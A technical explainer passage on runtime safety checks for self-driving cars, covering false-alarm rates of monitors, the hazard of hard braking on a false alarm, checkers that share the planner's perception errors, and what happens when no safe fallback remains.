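
Because danger is rare, most alarms will be false unless the monitor is extremely accurate. Suppose one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 80% of dangerous moments but also raises an alarm in 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 moments, it raises an average of about 100 false alarms and 0.8 correct ones, or about 125 false alarms for each correct one.

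A false alarm can itself cause a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If he is two seconds behind, he stops with less than 2 m to spare. If he is one second behind, he hits the ego vehicle with a speed difference of almost 14 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² instead, he avoids it even from one second behind.

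So the car can fall back on hard braking when an assumption fails, but this is also the most dangerous response to a false alarm. A sensible compromise is to brake gently at first and harder only if the danger persists, as in the example with the 38 m gap. That works only if the car keeps enough distance to delay hard braking safely.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A proof of fail-safe planning usually treats a stationary car as safe because others have to avoid it. That is reasonable at the kerb of a quiet street, but much less so in the middle lane of a motorway at night. The fallback may have to include a lane change to reach a better stopping place, which requires a safe gap in the next lane too.

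### When the checker makes the same mistake

Suppose the planner and the checker each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. If both rely on the same list of detected objects, they both miss him once in 1,000 cases, and the checker provides no protection against this error.

SafetyNet's planner and checker both used the car's single perception system. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but according to its 2025 post, the World Decoder generates both the trajectories and signals for validating them. The trajectories and these signals may therefore share some errors, although the validation layer may also use other information.

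The same applies to predictions. A checker that used the Cruise car's wrong prediction of the bus's movement in San Francisco would have approved the car's plan.

Engineers can also monitor the perception network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) automatically derives the weakest assumption about a network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe. It isn't feasible to prove that the network satisfies this assumption, so a monitor checks the outputs during operation. The monitor may well catch a position estimate that drifts dangerously, but it has no output to check if the network never detects a pedestrian.

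### No safe fallback left

The induction in fail-safe planning no longer holds when another road user exceeds the assumed limits. If a car cuts in 15 m ahead and brakes hard, the ego vehicle still has the fallback from the previous step, but the checker approved that fallback on the assumption that this wouldn't happen. There may be no manoeuvre left that is safe under the original assumptions. SafetyNet has a similar gap because it chooses the closest alternative that passes the tests, and sometimes none may pass.

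When an assumption fails, the car should usually brake as hard as the road allows. This often prevents a collision, because a driver who has broken one limit rarely goes on to do the worst thing possible. But a proof can no longer determine the right choice, so engineers have to decide beforehand whether the car should, for instance, risk being hit from behind to avoid hitting a cyclist, and they can only test how well it carries out that decision.
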